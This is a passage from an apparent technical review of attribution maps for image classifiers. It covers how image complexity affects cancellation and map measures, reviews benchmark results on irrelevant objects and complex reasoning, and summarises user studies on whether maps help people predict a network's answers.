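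On six collections, the rank correlation between the predictions and the ratings was between 0.73 and 0.89, where 1 means the same order. The method overestimated the complexity of images with regular patterns, such as rows of books or windows, probably because people see a repeated pattern as one thing. Adding a measure of symmetry raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.68 on one further collection and from 0.61 to 0.80 on another.

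Edge density is easier to compute. *AffectCity* (2026), a study of how people perceive building façades, runs an edge detector over the image and divides the number of edge pixels by the total number of pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with 5,000 edge pixels has an edge density of about 0.10. Another common measure is compressed file size, which is much smaller for a smooth sky than for foliage. Both measures respond mainly to texture. Television static, for example, compresses very badly although it contains no objects. Texture and extra objects affect attribution maps in different ways, so a study that measures only one can miss the effect of the other.

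### Measuring the reasoning

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) call a model's reasoning simple if it relies on a single region of the image and complex if it relies on interactions among several. For example, a network that detects baseball bats could look only at the bat. It could also ignore the bat and look for a hitter and a glove, or use the glove when a hitter is present and the bat otherwise. Networks using these three strategies might be equally accurate on ordinary photos, so you can't tell from the photo or the accuracy which kind of reasoning a network uses.

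To get around this, they made synthetic images and chose which objects determined the label. After training a network, they checked that it had learned the intended rule by testing it on new images that differed in only one object.

This isn't possible for a network already trained on ordinary photos. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) contains a measure that could serve as a rough substitute. It counts how many of the network's internal channels are needed to cover 80% of the attribution. If the largest channels have shares of 50%, 20% and 10%, the count is three. However, the count also depends on how specialised the channels are, since a network with very general channels may use nearly all of them for every decision. It also depends on the attribution method, including any errors the method makes.

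### Measuring the map

The usual measure of map complexity is entropy. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, first convert each attribution *aᵢ* into a share of the gross total and then compute the entropy of the shares:

$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

A map with four pixel shares of 0.25 has an entropy of 1.39, the maximum for four pixels. A map with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.17. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of pixels, which is 4 for the first map and about 1.2 for the second.

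The shares have to be calculated from absolute values, because dividing +100 and −99 by their net total of 1 would give "shares" of 100 and −99, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Entropy therefore doesn't depend on the signs. Scores of +100 and −99 have an entropy of 0.69, and so do +100 and +99, although the cancellation ratio is 0.995 for the first pair and 0 for the second. Bhatt and colleagues give an example in which averaging two maps makes the result more complex. The maps (−1, 0) and (0, +1) each have an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, +0.5), has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two scores. The average also has a net total of zero, which its entropy doesn't show.

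Entropy also doesn't depend on where pixels are. Scrambling the pixels of a map that clearly outlines a dog would make it look like static but leave its entropy unchanged.

Entropy also depends on resolution. If we enlarge a map from 28 by 28 to 224 by 224 pixels, each score splits into 64 equal parts and the entropy rises by ln 64, or 4.16, although the picture looks the same. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that read documents, divides the entropy by its maximum, so it always lies between 0 and 1. This makes maps of different sizes easier to compare, but it doesn't remove the effect completely. With the same enlargement, the normalized entropy of a map with a single non-zero pixel would still rise from 0 to 0.38.

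*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) uses a simpler measure, the number of nonzero scores. Pixel attributions are rarely exactly zero, so for images it is more practical to use the fraction of scores above a threshold, as *DocXEval* does. Both papers also use effective complexity, which is computed by removing inputs in order, starting with the lowest scores, until the output varies too much, and then counting the inputs left. Unlike entropy, effective complexity takes the network's behaviour into account, including interactions between inputs.

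*Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) accounts for the position of pixels by dividing the map into bright and dark ones and measuring the map's total variation. In the simplest version, total variation is the number of places where a bright pixel touches a dark one. The table compares three measures on two maps that each have 100 equal scores.

| Measure | Scores in one 10 by 10 square | Scores scattered singly |
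|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Number of non-zero scores | 100 | 100 |
| Total variation | 40 | 400 |

Compressed file size also depends on position. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) compared the file sizes of heatmaps for object photos from ImageNet and for more cluttered photos from two scene collections. Gradient maps saved as JPEGs averaged 22 KB for the object photos and 25 KB for the scenes, while LRP maps averaged 13 and 14 KB. The choice of method therefore affected file size much more than the type of photo did. The comparison between photo types is rough because the scenes and the objects went through different networks.

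None of these measures directly shows how hard a map is to read. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define complexity as the mental effort of understanding an explanation, but find that the formulas in the literature mostly measure the explanation's size. An elephant that fills the photo can produce a map with high entropy that is still easy to read. Low complexity also isn't always good, because if the network used twenty objects, a faithful map has to show all twenty.

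### More edges produce more pairs of opposite sign

Texture can increase cancellation because many early filters compute differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 5)$$

so that it responds only if the first pixel is more than 5 brighter than the second. In a nearly flat area with values of 100 and 98, the unit is off and contributes nothing to the map. At an edge with values of 100 and 50, it outputs 45. With a black baseline, the unit is on for the last 90% of the path, so integrated gradients gives the pixels +90 and −45.

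Each additional edge adds another pair of positive and negative contributions. Suppose a photo has ten such edges, and later layers count six as evidence for "dog" and four as evidence against it. The net total is 6 × 45 − 4 × 45 = 90, but the gross total is 10 × 135 = 1,350. The cancellation ratio is 0.93, compared with 0.67 for a single edge. If all ten edges counted for "dog", the ratio would stay at 0.67, so the increase comes from edges that count in opposite directions. Grass or foliage can have thousands of edges, which are unlikely to all count in the same direction.

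### Irrelevant objects and spread-out evidence

An extra object can receive large scores even if it has no effect on the decision. For example, the positive contributions of a parked car's pixels to the logit for "dog" might total +30 and the negative ones −30, which sum to zero. A map of absolute values would still show as much attribution on the car as on an object whose contributions are all positive and total +60. In the experiments by Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, attribution shifted towards irrelevant objects when they were visible.

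Some of this shift may come from measuring each object's share of the attribution. If the dog has 60 out of a gross total of 100, a car that adds 40 reduces the dog's share from 60% to 43% without changing the dog's scores. The car can also make the dog look dimmer on screen. If one pixel of the car scores twice as high as any pixel of the dog, a program that scales by the largest score will halve the dog's brightness.

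Individual contributions can also become too small to see when the evidence is spread over more pixels, because the logit difference between the image and the baseline doesn't normally grow in proportion to the number of relevant pixels. If the logit for "dog" is 12 above the baseline, the average contribution is 0.012 per pixel when the evidence covers 1,000 pixels, but only 0.0006 when it covers 20,000. Noise of about 0.005 per pixel would be less than half the first average but about eight times the second.

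The 2015 heatmap paper found signs that evidence is more spread out in cluttered photos. It replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with those the map ranked highest, until it had replaced 15.7% of the image. This order lowered the class score more than a random order did, but the difference was smaller for scenes than for object photos. The paper attributes this to cluttered scenes containing evidence almost everywhere, whereas the background matters less for recognising an object. If so, a map that is bright almost everywhere may accurately describe how the network recognises a scene.

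### Methods that hide random parts of the image

RISE is a method that makes maps without looking inside the network. It covers random parts of the image, runs the network on what is left and repeats this thousands of times. A pixel's score is roughly the network's average confidence when that pixel is visible:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_k)\, M_{k,i}$$

Here *N* is the number of masks, *p* is the chance that a pixel is visible, and *M*ₖ is mask *k*, which is 1 where the image is visible and 0 where it is covered. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Because *f* is a probability, the scores are never negative, so they can't cancel. But the method has a different problem with complex images. When a dog and a patch of wall are visible together, the wall gets as much credit as the dog. Sakowicz (2022) calls this saliency misattribution in *Detailed saliency maps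 generation using model-agnostic methods*.

For example, suppose the network's confidence in "dog" is 1 if at least one dog is visible and 0 otherwise. Each dog and each patch of background is visible in half of the masks, independently of the others. A dog then scores 1, because the confidence is always 1 when it is visible. With one dog in the photo, a patch of background scores 0.5, because the dog is also visible half of the time. With more dogs, the background's score rises:

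| Dogs in the photo | Score of each dog | Score of the background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

With five dogs, almost every mask leaves at least one of them visible, so the confidence is nearly always 1 whatever else the mask covers. The difference of 0.03 is then only about twice the random error in a single score, which is around 0.016 with 4,000 masks. Sakowicz writes that misattribution fades as the number of masks grows, but in this example only the random part does. The background becomes more even, while its score stays at 0.97.

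Some irrelevant regions are affected more than others. Sakowicz tested a photo with a dog at the top, a cat at the bottom right and nothing relevant at the bottom left. When he raised each part's chance of being visible to 90%, the empty corner became almost as bright as the dog on the map. The cat stayed dark because it raised the probability of "cat" and so lowered the probability of "dog". Neutral areas are therefore the most likely to be highlighted wrongly, and a busy photo usually has many of them.

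The edges of the masks cause another error, which Sakowicz calls feature slicing. He divided a photo of several goldfish into irregular cells, which each mask either showed or covered completely. With every fish in its own cell, the map showed which fish the network recognised most confidently. When he added a cell so that a new boundary cut through this fish, its score dropped and a different fish scored highest. After another cut, no part of the map stood out, although the photo still contained at least two fish that the network recognised easily. RISE reduces this effect by shifting its grid randomly from mask to mask, but a photo with many small objects has more objects for the boundaries to cut through.

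Smaller squares would help, but they require more runs of the network. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, point out that covering one square at a time requires a run for every square plus one for the original image. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels, that is 197 runs for an image of 224 by 224 pixels and 262,145 for one of 8,192 by 8,192. Using only 256 squares on the larger image would make each one 512 pixels wide, which could hide a small tumour or defect.

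Danese and colleagues' method divides a region further only if covering it changes the output. For the larger image, going down to squares of 16 pixels takes at most 73 runs if two regions at each level need dividing, and at most 297 if ten do. The number of runs therefore depends on how widely the evidence is spread. They also warn that the search can miss redundant evidence. If either of two dogs is enough for the prediction, covering only one doesn't change the output, so both can look unimportant.

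### Where, but not what

An attribution map shows where in the image the network's evidence was, but not what it was. A bright patch on a cyclist could come from the wheel, the colour of the jersey or the texture of the road behind the spokes. There may be only one plausible explanation when the background is plain, but a street scene can have several because objects can overlap within the same few pixels.

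The evidence can even be something missing from the image. The 2015 heatmap paper shows an LRP map of how well a handwritten 3 fits the class "9". An empty area at the upper left has negative scores because a 9 would have a stroke there that closes the loop. This is easy to work out for a digit because readers know what a 9 looks like, but it would be much harder in a photo of a kitchen.

The map also doesn't show how regions work together. If two regions both have the value 1 and the baseline is 0, integrated gradients gives each region ½ whether the network multiplies or averages the two values. But removing one region would reduce the product to 0 and the average only to ½. A reader has to consider three possible pairs in an image with three objects and 190 in an image with twenty, so the map reveals less about the complexity of the network's reasoning as the number of objects grows.

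Readers can struggle even when there are only two possible answers. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used maps to judge whether the photo or the caption mattered more to networks trained on photos with captions. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### A simple model of cancellation

Complex images and cancellation may be connected. If a map contains many unrelated positive and negative scores, the gross total grows faster than the net total as more scores are added. Suppose a map has *n* independent random scores from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The average absolute value of a score is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so the gross total is about 0.8σ*n*. The net total varies around zero with a standard deviation of σ√*n*, because most of the positive and negative scores cancel.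 The ratio of the typical net total to the gross total is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{n}}{\sigma n\sqrt{2/\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}} \approx \frac{1.25}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The table gives the values for σ = 1.

| Image size | Pixels | Gross total | Typical net total | Net as a share of gross | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28 | 784 | 626 | 28 | 4.5% | 0.955 |
| 224 by 224 | 50,176 | 40,035 | 224 | 0.6% | 0.994 |
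| 1,024 by 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 836,643 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.999 |

This calculation is only an illustration. The scores in it are pure noise, and real maps break its assumptions in several ways.

Real scores are not independent. If every block of 8 by 8 pixels shared a single score, a map of 224 by 224 pixels would have 784 independent values, and the ratio would go back up to 4.5%. Simply enlarging a photo therefore needn't increase the cancellation. The pairs of neighbouring scores with opposite signs that form at edges lower the ratio, because they cancel more than independent scores would.

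The mean usually isn't zero either. If the evidence favours the class even slightly, the net total grows in proportion to the number of pixels, as the gross total does. With a mean of only 0.05σ, the ratio would level off at about 6% instead of falling towards zero. Because such a small bias changes the result so much, the calculation is a poor guide to the cancellation ratio of any particular map.

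Completeness also means that the output fixes the net total. If the logit is always about 12 above the baseline and the individual scores stay the same size, the ratio falls even faster than in the table, from 1.9% at 28 by 28 pixels to 0.03% at 224 by 224.

The assumption of randomness is fairly reasonable. Gradients can fluctuate a lot from pixel to pixel, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) notes that averaging them along a path removes only some of the noise.

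However, a photo of a white wall can have as many pixels as a photo of a crowded street, so pixel count doesn't measure image complexity. The calculation applies to complexity only if *n* is the number of separate pieces of evidence, which is plausibly higher for the street. Researchers could test this by comparing cancellation ratios for photos of the same size with different numbers of edges and objects, using the same network, baseline and attribution method.

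## Do maps point to the wrong places more often when an image contains more?

If a network recognises baseball bats by the player's glove, an accurate map should highlight the glove. The pointing game, a common test, would mark that map wrong because it only checks whether the highest score falls inside the bat. Real networks do rely on an object's surroundings. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) mentions classifiers that miss a cow on a beach or detect a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. To find out whether extra objects make maps less accurate, researchers need to already know which parts of an image the network relies on.

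### A letter and two boxes

The most direct test is in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, where Kim and colleagues chose in advance the rule each network would be trained to follow. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels, with white objects at random places on a black background. An image can contain the letter A, the letter B or no letter. It can also contain a large box (10 by 10 pixels), a small box (4 by 4 pixels), both or neither, which makes 12 groups of images. The researchers labelled each group 0 or 1 in seven ways, to train networks to follow seven rules.

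| Rule | Reasoning | Lowest accuracy in any group |
|---|---|---|
| The letter decides | Simple | 100% |
| The large box decides | Simple | 100% |
| The answer is 1 only if both boxes are present | Complex | 97% |
| If the small box is present, the large box decides; if not, the letter does | Complex | 95% |
| If the large box is present, the small box decides; if not, the letter does | Complex | 91% |
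| If the small box is present, the letter decides; if not, the large box does | Complex | 90% |
| If the large box is present, the letter decides; if not, the small box does | Complex | 92% |

The networks were highly accurate in every group, which confirms that they learned their rules. Kim and colleagues left out any group to which a rule does not apply, such as images without a letter for the letter rule.

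They made maps with 15 versions of ten methods and calculated two focus scores, the share of the attribution on relevant objects and the share on irrelevant objects. The remaining attribution is on the background. A method succeeded in a group if the relevant share was above 0.5, and failed if the irrelevant share was larger than the relevant one.

### More objects, same reasoning

With the two simple rules, most methods put, on average, more than half of the attribution on the relevant object. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, an older method related to guided backpropagation.

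Adding an irrelevant object lowered the relevant share for every method. For example, for the network that used only the large box, the box's share was lower when a letter was present. Images with fewer objects always had a higher relevant share than images with more. Only DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule succeeded for both simple rules in every group that contained relevant and irrelevant objects.

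This is good evidence that the extra objects caused the change. Within each setting, the same trained network processed all the images and got nearly all of them right, so only the content of the images differed.

The size of the effect depends on the measure. Kim and colleagues also used intersection over union, which selects as many of the brightest pixels as the relevant object has and measures how well they overlap with it. They found that the number of objects made little difference on this measure, and they illustrate why with a map that scores each pixel of the relevant object 1 and each pixel of another object 0.8. The focus scores are 0.75 for the relevant object and 0.24 for the other, but the overlap scores are 1 and 0 because the selection leaves out the other object.

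The two results are compatible if the irrelevant objects were highlighted, but less strongly than the relevant one. The average scores per pixel suggest this was usually so. The relevant object always had the higher average with the large-box rule, and there were only occasional exceptions with the letter rule.

Extra objects therefore spread the attribution out more than they moved its brightest point. The spread still makes it hard to tell which objects the network used. Integrated gradients highlighted almost every object, whichever rule the network followed. In one image, the large box looked like the most important object even for the network that used only the letter.

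### More complex reasoning

With the five complex rules, the relevant share dropped for every method, mostly to below 0.5 on average. Only LRP with the epsilon rule succeeded in every group, and only for the network that needed both boxes. For that network, only two groups counted because the others didn't contain both relevant and irrelevant objects.

The scores also varied a lot between groups. One rule uses the small box when the large box is present and the letter when it is absent. Under this rule, most methods succeeded in a group without the large box, where the letter is relevant, but all methods failed in groups with the large box, where the letter is irrelevant. Thirteen of the 15 versions had their lowest relevant share in the group with the large box and the letter B, where most versions put more attribution on the letter than on the box.

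The networks for complex rules were larger, with four convolutional layers instead of three, and most were trained on far more images (150,000 instead of 16,000 or 24,000). The comparison between simple and complex reasoning is therefore less controlled than the one between few and many objects. However, Kim and colleagues found the same drop when they repeated the experiments on two standard networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, so the difference in size can't fully explain it.

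Another difficulty is that an object can be irrelevant under the rule and still deserve a non-zero attribution. In the group with the large box and the letter B, the correct answer is 0. Suppose the network's score for "0" is 1 for this image, 1 for the box alone, 0 for the letter alone and 0.5 for a blank image. We can then calculate the Shapley values:

- Adding the box raises the score by 0.5 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes after the letter, so the box gets +0.75.
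- Adding the letter lowers the score by 0.5 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes after the box, so the letter gets −0.25.

A correctly computed map would therefore put a quarter of the gross total on an object that the test counts as irrelevant, so a perfect score isn't always the right target. This can't explain why most methods attributed more to the letter than to the box.

### How focus scores treat negative attributions

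In the Shapley example, keeping the signs would give the box 0.75 out of a net total of 0.5, or 150%. Kim and colleagues note that their two focus scores can't add up to more than 1, which implies that they first made all the attribution scores non-negative. They don't say whether they used absolute values or deleted the negative scores, and this choice can affect whether a method passes.

For example, suppose the relevant box's scores total +6, and an irrelevant letter has positive scores of +4 and negative scores of −4.

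| Negative scores | Share on the box | Share on the letter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 100% | 0% | Success |
| Deleted | 60% | 40% | Success |
| Made positive | 43% | 57% | Failure |

If Kim and colleagues used absolute values, some of the attribution on irrelevant objects could consist of positive and negative scores that cancel when summed. The map would still be hard to read, but its sums over each region could be right.

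### Questions about crowded scenes

Arras and colleagues tested a network on more realistic images. They rendered 10,000 scenes, each with 3 to 10 geometric objects on a grey surface, and asked the network questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Asking a new question about the same image changes which object is relevant.

They knew less about the network's reasoning than Kim and colleagues did, because they assumed that a network that answered correctly had looked at the right object. To check this assumption, they repeated the test with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02, which supports the assumption.

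The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. The table shows where the attribution fell for the correct answers. The last column covers only large, clearly visible target objects. The shares for other objects and the background are calculated from the paper's figures for the target and for all objects together.

| Method | Right object | Other objects | Background | Right object, if large |
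|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, best version | 85% | 11% | 4% | 91% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 80% | 10% | 10% | 88% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 26% | 3% | 80% |
| SmoothGrad | 60% | 13% | 27% | 80% |
| Guided backpropagation | 58% | 14% | 28% | 76% |
| Plain gradient | 49% | 17% | 34% | 82% |
| Gradient times input | 43% | 13% | 44% | 77% |
| Grad-CAM | 9% | 23% | 68% | 29% |

When integrated gradients put attribution in the wrong place, it was nearly always on another object. The plain gradient misplaced twice as much attribution on the background as on other objects. A crowded scene could therefore affect the two methods differently, since extra objects give integrated gradients more wrong places to highlight.

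These figures are optimistic because Arras and colleagues chose the version of each method that did best on this test, and the best of ten ways to turn three signed channel scores into one positive number. For the shares in the table, squaring the scores usually worked best, which gives more weight to the pixels with the largest scores. For example, two pixels with scores of 3 and 1 have 75% and 25% of the total, but 90% and 10% after squaring.

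The results also average over scenes with 3 to 10 objects, so they don't show whether the maps become less accurate as the number rises. The share of LRP relevance on the right object rose from 85% to 90% when the network's confidence in its answer was close to 100%. Arras and colleagues suggest that a network with low confidence may actually attend to several objects. If so, a map that highlights two similar spheres could be accurate, because the network was attending to both.

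They found a much smaller effect of complex reasoning than Kim and colleagues did. For questions that involve comparisons or spatial relations, the share on the objects the question singles out was 82% for LRP and 67% for integrated gradients, only 3 and 4 points lower than for simple questions. SmoothGrad dropped by 11 points, and guided backpropagation improved by 7. A complex question can single out several objects, which makes the target easier to hit, and the comparison leaves out counting questions, on which the network was less accurate. Still, complex reasoning doesn't seem to make every method's maps much worse.

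### Why the rankings differ

The two tests gave conflicting results for LRP. The epsilon rule was the only method that succeeded in every group for a complex rule with the letter and boxes, but Arras and colleagues found that it did very poorly when they used it in every layer. Their best version of LRP used the positive-only rule in all hidden layers.

The black background probably explains much of this. With a tiny ε, the epsilon rule is almost the same as gradient times input, which gives a black pixel a score of zero. In the test by Kim and colleagues, such methods could therefore put almost no attribution on the background. The four weakest methods in their simple settings don't multiply by the pixel value, so they lacked this advantage. In the rendered scenes, gradient times input put 44% of its attribution on the grey background. For the same reason, integrated gradients scored only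 27% there with a black baseline, compared with 71% when the baseline was the average colour of the training images.

Guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP did well in the rendered scenes even though Sixt and colleagues found that such methods lose information about the class. Arras and colleagues point out that their network has only 12 layers, and that the question changes the activity in its hidden layers. An ordinary classifier processes a photo of a dog and a cat the same way until the last layer, whichever class the map is for. Positive-only rules follow the active neurons, so they can highlight the right object if the question changes which neurons are active.

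Grad-CAM's 9% contrasts with its result in the tests by Khakzar and colleagues, where its highest score usually fell inside the right object. Its maps are coarse, so they spill over the edges of small objects even when they are centred correctly. People also normally apply different methods at different layers. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) found that the differences between some methods almost disappear when they are compared at the same layers. The follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), found that LRP can beat all the other methods, but only with carefully chosen rules, and that its success depends on the network's architecture.

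### Textured backgrounds

Kim and colleagues also replaced the black background with photos of baseball stadiums and trained new networks, which were 93% to 99% accurate. The worst relevant shares fell far below 0.5 for every method, even with simple rules. A background of random coloured pixels also lowered the scores, but less. Part of the drop may come from losing the advantage of black pixels, and the networks also differed, so this is a less clean test of image complexity than adding an object.

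*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) places T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on random noise, smoothed noise and ImageNet photos. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels just outside a shape can act as suppressors. In one of the four tasks, every image contains both shapes, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. Neither shape predicts the class on its own, so the network must combine two regions.

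They tested 16 attribution methods on three types of model. Many popular methods often did no better than random maps or edge detectors that don't use the network. But the test counts any score on the background as an error, even on suppressors that the network uses. It also accepts any network with at least 80% accuracy, so some may not have learned the intended rule well.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) reached a different conclusion about backgrounds in *FunnyBirds*. They rendered 50 species of artificial bird that differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. To measure a part's importance, they removed it and recorded how much the output changed. The training images included birds with missing parts, so such images weren't new to the networks. They also tried textured parts and real photos as backgrounds, but found that their analysis was "largely unaffected" because the networks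 learned to ignore them.

This may conflict less with the stadium result than it seems. One of the measures checks whether the parts with the highest scores are also the most important ones. Suppose three parts of a bird have scores of 6, 3 and 1, in line with their real importance. If the background gets another 10, the parts' scores still correlate perfectly with their importance, but their share of the attribution falls from 100% to 50%. A textured background can therefore make a map messier without changing which part of the bird looks most important.

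### Changing the image but not the model

A grid of photos is a simple way to add content without retraining the network. For example, a test might put a dog, a cat, a car and a boat in one image and check whether the map for "dog" stays on the dog. But the network may use the cat as evidence against "dog", so attribution on the cat isn't necessarily a mistake. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* therefore includes a version in which the output for a class has no connection to the other photos, so any attribution on them must be wrong. Hesse and colleagues object that grids are unlike the images the network was trained on.

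Extra content can also change how a model reasons. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines models that write out their reasoning before answering a question about an image. More and larger distracting objects led the models to mention more of the distractors' properties, and the share of such mentions strongly influenced the answers. The paper does not concern attribution maps, but it shows that an object irrelevant to the question can still affect the model.

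One way around this is to replace the trained network with a formula. *ShapBPT* (2026) uses an ideal model whose output is the share of the target object's pixels that are visible:

$$\nu(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Here *S* is the set of visible pixels and *G* is the set of pixels in the target object. If half of a dog is visible, the output is 0.5, however many cars surround it, so any attribution on a car would be the method's error. The paper applies this model to 574 photos, so it combines realistic images with a known computation. But the model is linear and has no hidden layers, so it can't show what happens when evidence cancels inside a network, and Grad-CAM doesn't work on it.

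*XAI-Units* (2025) also favours handmade models, because knowing how someone generated the labels isn't enough to know how a trained network arrives at them. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by checking accuracy separately for each group.

Their images are still very simple, and their threshold of 0.5 is somewhat arbitrary. The focus scores also favour large objects. If each of the small box's 16 pixels scores 1 and each of the large box's 100 pixels scores 0.2, the large box still gets more of the total, 20 compared with 16.

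Maps may do worse on real photos than in these artificial tests. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that a benchmark can make attribution methods look too good if the relevant objects stand out visually, as white shapes on black do. Kim and colleagues see their results as a rough upper limit on how well the methods would do in practice.

### Tests on newer networks

Most of these experiments used small convolutional networks. Recent benchmarks cover larger and more modern networks, but it is less certain how those networks reach their answers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) sets up a comparison of 13 methods on eight convolutional networks and vision transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photos. Its location test relies on object outlines, so it has the same weakness as the pointing game. The tests on vision transformers by Wróbel and colleagues also rely on object locations. None of these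 benchmarks adds irrelevant objects while keeping a known rule fixed, so the experiment with the letter and boxes is still the best evidence on how adding such objects affects the maps.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, studied detectors that were built on large pretrained vision models to identify AI-generated product photos. To avoid assuming where the network should look, they removed the region each map highlighted and checked whether the detector's score fell more than it did with a random map.

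With a detector that classified 96 of 100 partly edited photos as real, Kuturin and colleagues found no advantage for any map over a random one. With a better detector, 12 of 17 maps beat the random map on edited photos, but only 8 did on fully generated ones. This fits the idea that spread-out evidence is harder to map, since the evidence in a generated photo covers the whole image rather than one edited object. However, the two sets of photos differ in other ways too, and the researchers caution that failing to beat a random map in a test of this size doesn't prove that a map is uninformative.

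## Do attribution maps help people less on complex images?

User studies show that attribution maps help people with some tasks and not with others, but the studies don't show that image complexity is the reason. In the largest study, maps helped most when a network relied on the background of a photo, and didn't help when it had to tell two similar foxes apart. These tasks differ in many ways besides how much the photos contain.

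### Learning to predict a network

Someone who understands how a network decides should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used this idea to test six attribution methods on 1,150 people, whom they recruited online. After screening out people who had misunderstood or ignored the instructions, they analysed the answers of 723. Each participant worked with one of three classifiers:

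- The first distinguished huskies from wolves. It had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- The second assigned leaves to one of two plant families. The researchers chose families that people can't tell apart by the shape of the leaf, only by finer details such as the veins and the edge.
- The third was an ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

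In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong on half the photos, so someone who always named the right animal would correctly predict only half its answers.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Six groups saw maps with the images they studied, and each group's maps came from a different method. Another group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of eye-catching areas, made without using the classifier. Nobody saw maps with the new images, because a map can reveal the classifier's answer.

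The usefulness score is the accuracy with maps divided by the accuracy without them, averaged over the three rounds. A score of 1 means no gain. Asterisks mark statistically significant gains.

| Maps shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
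| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

No method helped with the foxes. The scores below 1 aren't significant either, so the study doesn't show that maps did any harm there.

The scores exaggerate the difference between the huskies and the leaves. People without maps already predicted 75% of the answers for the leaves, so even perfect predictions would have scored only about 1.33, less than Grad-CAM scored on the huskies. Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from 62% to 82% for the huskies and from 75% to 83% for the leaves. For the foxes, average accuracy was 60% without maps, which left plenty of room for improvement, but it was 54% with Grad-CAM.

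The best method also changed from task to task. Colin and colleagues suggest that the best choice depends on the size of the features the classifier uses. Grad-CAM's maps are good at showing that a whole background matters, but too coarse to pick out the veins of a leaf. The plain gradient breaks up a large background into scattered pixels, which matters less when the evidence is thin lines.

### Why maps didn't help with the foxes

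Colin and colleagues examined three possible explanations. The first was that the fox maps were less faithful to the classifier. They deleted the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the class score fell, but the results for the foxes were not distinctive. Methods that did better on this test were, if anything, slightly less useful to people, and two other measures of faithfulness predicted usefulness no better. The deletion test may partly explain these results, since Nam and Lee argued that deleting scattered pixels can disrupt a network more than deleting a compact patch.

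They also measured each map's complexity by its compressed size. Simpler maps were clearly more useful for the huskies, but the results for the leaves were inconclusive. The fox maps weren't complex enough, compared with the others, to explain why they didn't help.

They favour perceptual similarity as the explanation, meaning how alike the highlighted parts of the two classes look. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, people learn that the ears matter but not whether the classifier responds to pointed ears, wide ears or a certain colour. With the huskies, knowing where to look is nearly enough, because people can easily tell snow from grass.

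To test this, they cut out the areas that each method highlighted and compared them across the two classes with LPIPS, an automatic measure that approximates human judgements of similarity. On their scale, where higher means more similar, the six methods scored 0.24 to 0.31 for the huskies, 0.28 to 0.44 for the leaves, and 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes. Higher similarity was associated with lower usefulness. In the husky task, Grad-CAM had the lowest similarity and was the most useful, while gradient times input had the highest similarity and tied for least useful.

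Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop helping above a certain level of similarity, but their figures don't fit a sharp threshold. Integrated gradients scored 0.411 for the leaves, slightly higher than any method did for the foxes, and still helped people significantly. The comparison also covers only three tasks, which differ in the network used, in what people already knew and in how the network classified images. The husky classifier followed a simple rule that people could discover. The fox classifier's mistakes may have had many causes, in which case fifteen examples might not be enough to learn a rule, with or without maps.

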